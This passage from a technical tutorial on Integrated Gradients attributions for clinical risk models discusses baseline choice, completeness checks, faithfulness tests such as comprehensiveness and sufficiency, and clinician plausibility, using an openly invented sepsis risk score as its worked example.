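Ten times as many steps make the gap ten times smaller. Taking the slope at the middle of each step would give the exact answer here with any number of steps, because both slopes change at a constant rate along the line.

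With five steps, the gap is 30% of the difference in output but only 3% of the combined size of the two attributions. The first percentage is much higher because a large positive attribution and a large negative one nearly cancel, leaving a small difference in output. Reporting the gap itself along with the attributions lets readers compare it with both the difference in output and the combined size.

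PyHealth uses 50 steps by default and averages the slopes at 51 points, including both ends of the line. If a model's output changes only in the middle of the line, the slope is zero at both ends, so the two end points add nothing to the sum but still count in the average. This would make the attributions about 2% too small. With five steps, as in several of the documentation's examples, they would be about 17% too small.

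PyHealth computes attributions for the logit, so a developer has to compare the sum of the attributions with a difference in logits. With the average intensive-care patient as the baseline, the attributions sum to 2.45. If we treat the invented risk score as a logit, the difference in probability is only 0.28, and a developer who compared the sum with that number would wrongly conclude that there was an error.

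A small gap doesn't guarantee that each attribution is accurate, because errors can cancel. For the model $F = a^2 - b^2$, with both features rising from 0 to 1, five steps give attributions of +1.2 and −1.2 if the slope is measured at the end of each step. The correct values are +1 and −1, but the gap is still zero. Doubling the number of steps and comparing each attribution with its earlier value would reveal this error.

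Passing the check also doesn't show whether the baseline suits the question. With enough steps, the all-zero baseline passes, even though it compares the patient with somebody who has no circulation.

### The baseline's output and its distance from real data

Reporting the model's output for the baseline lets readers calculate the total that the attributions add up to, which is the patient's output minus the baseline's. It can also expose a poor baseline. If the invented score is treated as a logit, the risk of sepsis is 98% for the all-zero baseline, 68% for the average intensive-care patient and 30% for the healthy person. Most clinicians would see that the 98% is wrong, and 30% is also too high for a healthy person. In a real model, this would probably be because the training data contained few healthy people, making the model's output for one unreliable.

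Measuring how far the baseline and the path are from real patients, as described earlier, helps show whether this has happened. But a realistic record can still be the wrong comparison. For example, using a patient's real record from yesterday as the baseline can't explain why the patient is sicker than the rest of the ward.

Developers who use a library's default baseline should check what it is. For continuous measurements, PyHealth sets every baseline value to 0.01. This is close to the training mean if the inputs are standardised, but in raw units it is a lactate of 0.01 mmol/L and a blood pressure of 0.01 mmHg. It is easy to use the default without noticing. The example code in PyHealth's (2025) announcement of its interpretability tools ran IG without specifying a baseline.

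### Trying other defensible baselines

The next check is to repeat the explanation with other baselines a reasonable colleague might have chosen. The team should list these baselines before seeing any results, for the same reason it should write down the main baseline in advance.

This example uses an invented linear score that rises by 0.7 for each mmol/L of lactate, 0.02 for each beat per minute of heart rate, 0.03 for each year of age and 0.5 for each mg/dL of creatinine, and falls by 0.06 for each mmHg of blood pressure. The patient has a lactate of 4, a heart rate of 110, an age of 70, a creatinine of 1.4 and a blood pressure of 60. The table shows the attributions, with the baseline values in brackets.

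| Finding | Average ward patient | Median ward patient | Healthy adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +1.40 (2) | +1.68 (1.6) | +2.10 (1) |
| Pressure | +0.90 (75) | +1.02 (77) | +1.80 (90) |
| Heart rate | +0.40 (90) | +0.44 (88) | +0.80 (70) |
| Age | +0.12 (66) | +0.06 (68) | +0.75 (45) |
| Creatinine | −0.05 (1.5) | +0.15 (1.1) | +0.25 (0.9) |

The average and the median both represent a typical patient on the ward, so the answer is uncertain where their results differ. Lactate contributes most in both columns, and four of the five signs agree. Creatinine's sign differs because the patient's value lies between the average and the median. The team can report that lactate contributed most, but it shouldn't tell a doctor that creatinine lowered the score. If an important finding changes between the two baselines, the team needs a more precise definition of "typical".

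Using a healthy adult as the baseline answers a different question from using the average ward patient. Age gets six times as much credit with the healthy adult baseline, since 70 is old for a healthy adult but ordinary for the ward. Both numbers are right, but averaging them would answer neither question. The team should report the two explanations separately and label each with its baseline.

A rank correlation such as Kendall's tau measures how similarly two explanations rank the features. When features are ranked by the size of their attributions, the average and median baselines order one pair out of ten differently, which gives a tau of 0.8. The average and healthy-adult baselines give a tau of 1, even though creatinine's attribution has opposite signs under the two. Tau also counts every pair equally. In a record of 200 diagnosis codes, most attributions may be close to zero and swap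 places at random, so tau can be low even when both explanations have the same top five features. The signs and the overlap among the top features are therefore worth reporting too.

One patient's explanation may be unusually stable or fragile. Repeating the comparison for several hundred patients shows how often the leading feature changes. But stability is weak evidence if the baselines hardly differ. For example, after standardisation, a baseline of zeros is the same as the training mean, so the two will always give identical explanations.

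### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Sensitivity analysis shows how much an explanation depends on the baseline, but not whether the model relies on the features the explanation ranks highest. Researchers check this with tests of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation describes the model's behaviour. Most of these tests remove features and measure how the prediction changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) connect this to the way people judge whether something mattered, by imagining the same situation without it.

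Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the class that the model originally predicted, and let $x_{:q}$ be the $q\%$ of features ranked highest. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the prediction when those features are removed, and sufficiency is the average fall when only those features remain:

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B}\big[p(x) - p(x \setminus x_{:q})\big]$$

$$\text{Suff} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B}\big[p(x) - p(x_{:q})\big]$$

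Here $x \setminus x_{:q}$ is the record without the top features, and $B$ is a set of percentages. PyHealth uses 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% by default, and cites ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for text models, as the source of the measure. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Suppose a patient's record has 20 codes and the model gives a probability of 0.80.

| Share of codes | Codes | Probability without them | Probability with only them |
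|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the third column, 0.236, and sufficiency is the average fall in the last column, 0.30. The first code counts twice because the software always selects at least one code. Both scores depend on the chosen percentages, so they are not comparable with scores from a study that used different ones, such as 25, 50 and 99%.

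Both measures use probabilities, so they change little when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. If removing a code lowers the logit by 2, a prediction of 0.999 falls to 0.993, while a prediction of 0.70 falls to 0.24. An average over many patients therefore mostly reflects the patients with less certain predictions.

PyHealth picks the top 10% separately within each type of input. If a record has 100 diagnosis codes and 100 laboratory values, it removes ten of each, even when the twenty largest attributions all belong to laboratory values. If a poor baseline doubled every laboratory attribution, the chart that a clinician sees would change a great deal, but both scores would stay the same.

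### A comparison of methods on hospital records

In a 2026 reproducibility study, Fan and colleagues used these two measures to compare six explanation methods on the MIMIC-IV hospital dataset. The methods were IG, DeepLIFT, LIME, Kernel SHAP (which approximates Shapley values), Chefer (the method that combines attention weights with gradients) and GIM, a gradient method designed for language models. The tasks were to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The datasets held between 137,778 and 220,853 samples, and the researchers explained about 1,000 of them for each comparison.

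They trained three models for each task: a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and StageNet with an added attention layer. They scored each method by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, which would give 0.165 for the 20-code patient.

| Compared with | Combinations in which IG scored higher |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 9 of 9 |
| LIME | 9 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 8 of 9 |
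| GIM | 8 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 7 of 9 |
| Chefer (attention models only) | 2 of 6 |

DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than the random ranking in three of the nine combinations, and GIM did worse in two. A popular method can therefore perform no better than chance on a particular model.

The methods also differed in computing time. The researchers estimated that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take about 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 with LIME. They found IG 36% faster than LIME, or about 40 hours for the same task, and Chefer about 15 times faster than IG. A team that wants to repeat IG with five baselines for a whole hospital population would need to allow for the extra computing time or use a sample.

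Some of the nine combinations provide little evidence about useful clinical models. The transformer predicted length of stay with 24% accuracy, compared with 59% for StageNet. For ketoacidosis, the reported accuracy and F1 scores imply that at most about 0.3% of the test samples were true cases, so 1,000 random samples would include at most about three. The results for that task therefore mainly concern explanations of predictions that patients did not have the condition.

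Fan and colleagues ran IG with 50 steps but don't state its baseline or what replaced the removed features. (The entry called "Baseline" in their results is the random ranking.) They published their code through PyHealth. In its current version, the default IG baseline is the unknown-code token for codes and 0.01 for continuous values, while the removal test replaces codes with padding and, by default, continuous values with zero. If the study used similar settings, IG and the removal test shared almost the same reference for laboratory values but not for codes. This could have given IG an advantage, but we can't tell how large it was without the settings.

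### Why removal tests are partly circular

A removal test replaces each feature with another value, which is itself a baseline. The test tends to favour explanations whose baseline is close to the replacement values, as the tests with blurred photographs showed.

The invented risk score, again treated as a logit, illustrates this. It gives the patient at (4, 60) a predicted probability of 0.961. The table shows how far that probability falls when a test replaces only the top-ranked feature.

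| Replacement values | Fall if lactate ranks first | Fall if pressure ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros (0, 0) | 0.362 | −0.039 |
| Average intensive-care patient (2, 75) | 0.103 | 0.080 |
| Healthy person (1, 90) | 0.211 | 0.271 |

IG ranks lactate first when the baseline is all zeros or the average patient, and pressure first when it is the healthy person. In every row, the ranking that scores best is the one IG produces when its baseline matches the replacement values. A team could therefore make the healthy baseline look the most faithful by replacing features with healthy values, or make it look less faithful by using the ward's averages instead.

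In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is exactly the feature's IG attribution for a baseline of $r$. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that IG is among the optimal methods for a linear model when the test replaces features with zeros. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the expected change in the output is half the feature's weight, whatever the feature's value, so the plain gradient is optimal and IG usually isn't.

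They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on a large image classifier, using over 2,000 photographs and 11 ways of replacing pixels. One test, called deletion, replaces the top-ranked pixels step by step, much as comprehensiveness does. Its ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on how the pixels were replaced. They ran each method with the default settings of the Xplique software library, whose *Integrated Gradients* documentation gives zero as IG's default baseline. Since IG's explanation stayed the same, the changes in its rank seem to come from the test.

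A second test, insertion, resembles sufficiency because it starts from a fully replaced image and restores the top-ranked pixels. Its rankings were much more stable, but this was because, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network treated as unlike its training data. Methods did well if they quickly made the image recognisable again. Sufficiency probably has the same weakness in clinical data, because keeping the top 1% of a record means replacing the other 99%.

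### Reducing the circularity

The simplest remedy is to run the test with several replacement values. If one baseline's explanations score best with zeros, averages and values from random patients, the choice of replacement is unlikely to explain the result. If the best-scoring baseline changes with the replacement, as it does in the table above, the test can't show which baseline is better. It can still be used to compare two methods that share a baseline, provided that the replacement values match it, because both methods then explain the same change in output that the test measures.

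Describing how a test removes or replaces inputs is as important as reporting its score. For example, Amirahmadi and colleagues report better scores for the mean embedding. Those scores would be strong evidence if the test deleted codes, but much weaker evidence if it replaced them with the mean embedding.

A more sophisticated replacement can bring new problems. Picard and colleagues wanted one that removes information while keeping the image realistic, but found that the usual replacements improve one at the expense of the other. The network often predicted a class confidently even when the image consisted entirely of replacement pixels. They therefore searched for an image that sets the activations in the network's last hidden layer to zero. It was a better compromise by their measures, but they measured removal by the size of the network's raw scores, which the search had pushed down.

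Generative models can fill gaps so realistically that they restore the information a test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow, so the prediction stays the same and an explanation that correctly highlighted the snow looks wrong. The same would happen with clinical data if a test removed systolic pressure and a model filled it in from the diastolic and pulse pressures. Systolic pressure is the sum of those two, so the model would recover it exactly, and it would seem not to matter to the prediction.

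*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) points out that removing features makes the test records different from the training data, so a fall in performance may have nothing to do with the importance of the removed features. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) is a different remedy, which removes the top-ranked features from both the training and test sets, then trains a new network. A better ranking should cause a larger loss of accuracy.

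However, the new network may learn to use features that the original one didn't use. If pulse pressure is removed, the new network can compute it from the other two columns, so accuracy doesn't fall even if the original network relied heavily on pulse pressure. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) makes the related criticism that replacing individual pixels often fails to remove the important information, so performance hardly changes.

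The pattern of removal can also reveal the label. If an explanation ranks lactate first only in patients with sepsis, the retrained network can learn that a removed lactate value means sepsis. Retraining for every baseline also takes a lot of computation.

A team can test explanations against a known answer by taking real patient records, generating synthetic outcomes from a formula, training a network on them and checking whether its explanations match the formula. The GOAR paper used known features in this way to validate its test. Keeping the real records preserves the correlations between measurements, which a fully synthetic table would lose.

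The correct attributions for synthetic data also depend on the baseline. If the formula that generated the data is linear, the correct attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which changes with $x'$. Synthetic data therefore can't show that the average ward patient is a better comparison than a healthy person, but they can show that a baseline leads IG to credit features that the formula ignores, or that the path passes through regions where the network's output is erratic. A network trained on a simple formula may also be much less erratic than one trained on real outcomes, so a baseline that works well on synthetic data may not work well on real data.

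### Agreement with clinicians

The last check is to show the explanations to clinicians or compare them with annotations. This kind of agreement is usually called *plausibility*, and it has often been the only check. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve* (2024) notes that earlier studies of the healthcare text problem it addresses relied on human ratings, inspected examples or overlap with marked evidence, and that none assessed faithfulness.

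Clinicians' agreement with an explanation is weak evidence that it is faithful, because they are judging the patient, while the explanation is meant to describe the model. If a model relies on which ward ordered a test, a doctor will think a faithful explanation is wrong and accept an unfaithful one that highlights lactate. Geiger and colleagues saw a version of this gap between plausibility and faithfulness when they erased all attributions outside the diseased region and results on ablation tests did not reliably improve.

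As with the generated healthy images, a healthy baseline can make IG look plausible even for a useless model. Suppose a patient has 30 measurements, of which 27 equal the healthy values and three are abnormal. Even if the network has random weights, IG will assign all the credit to those three. A clinician would probably say the explanation picked out the right findings.

A team can test whether the baseline is making the explanations look plausible by randomising the model's weights and computing the attributions again. If clinicians rate the new explanations almost as highly, the plausibility came from the baseline. The team can also train a model with a deliberate fault, such as relying on an irrelevant column, and see whether clinicians can find the fault from the explanations. If they can, the explanations are useful for auditing, which an approval rating can't show.

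Clinicians are still the right people to judge whether the comparison makes sense. They can say whether a pressure of 90 is a reasonable normal value for an elderly patient, or whether "the average ward patient" mixes groups that nobody would compare. An attribution with a surprising sign is also a good reason to check for a unit error, a badly chosen baseline or a real fault in the model, but there is a risk that the team will change the baseline until the surprise disappears.

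### A filled-in example

The following report explains the invented risk score for the patient with a lactate of 4 and a pressure of 60. The entries for distance and for the spread of ward patients are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why is this patient's score higher than that of the average patient on the intensive-care ward? |
| Baseline | Mean of the ward's patients: lactate 2 mmol/L, mean arterial pressure 75 mmHg |
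| Output scale | Logit |
| Output for the baseline | 0.75 (a risk of 68%) |
| Output for the patient | 3.20 (a risk of 96%) |
| Distance from real data | Baseline and path within the range that covers 95% of held-out patients |
| Attributions | Lactate +1.33, pressure +1.13 |
| Steps | 50, with the slope taken at the end of each step |
| Completeness gap | +0.003 (the attributions sum to 2.453, and the outputs differ by 2.450) |
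| Same question, median ward patient (1.6, 77) | Lactate +1.58, pressure +1.26 |
| Same question, averaged over all ward patients | Lactate +1.29, pressure +1.09 |
| Different question, healthy person (1, 90) | Lactate +1.88, pressure +2.18 |

Most of this belongs in a file that an auditor can open. The doctor needs a shorter version next to the chart: "The model's predicted risk is 96% for this patient and 68% for the average patient on this ward. Raised lactate contributes slightly more to the difference than low blood pressure does. When this patient is compared with a healthy person instead, low blood pressure contributes more."
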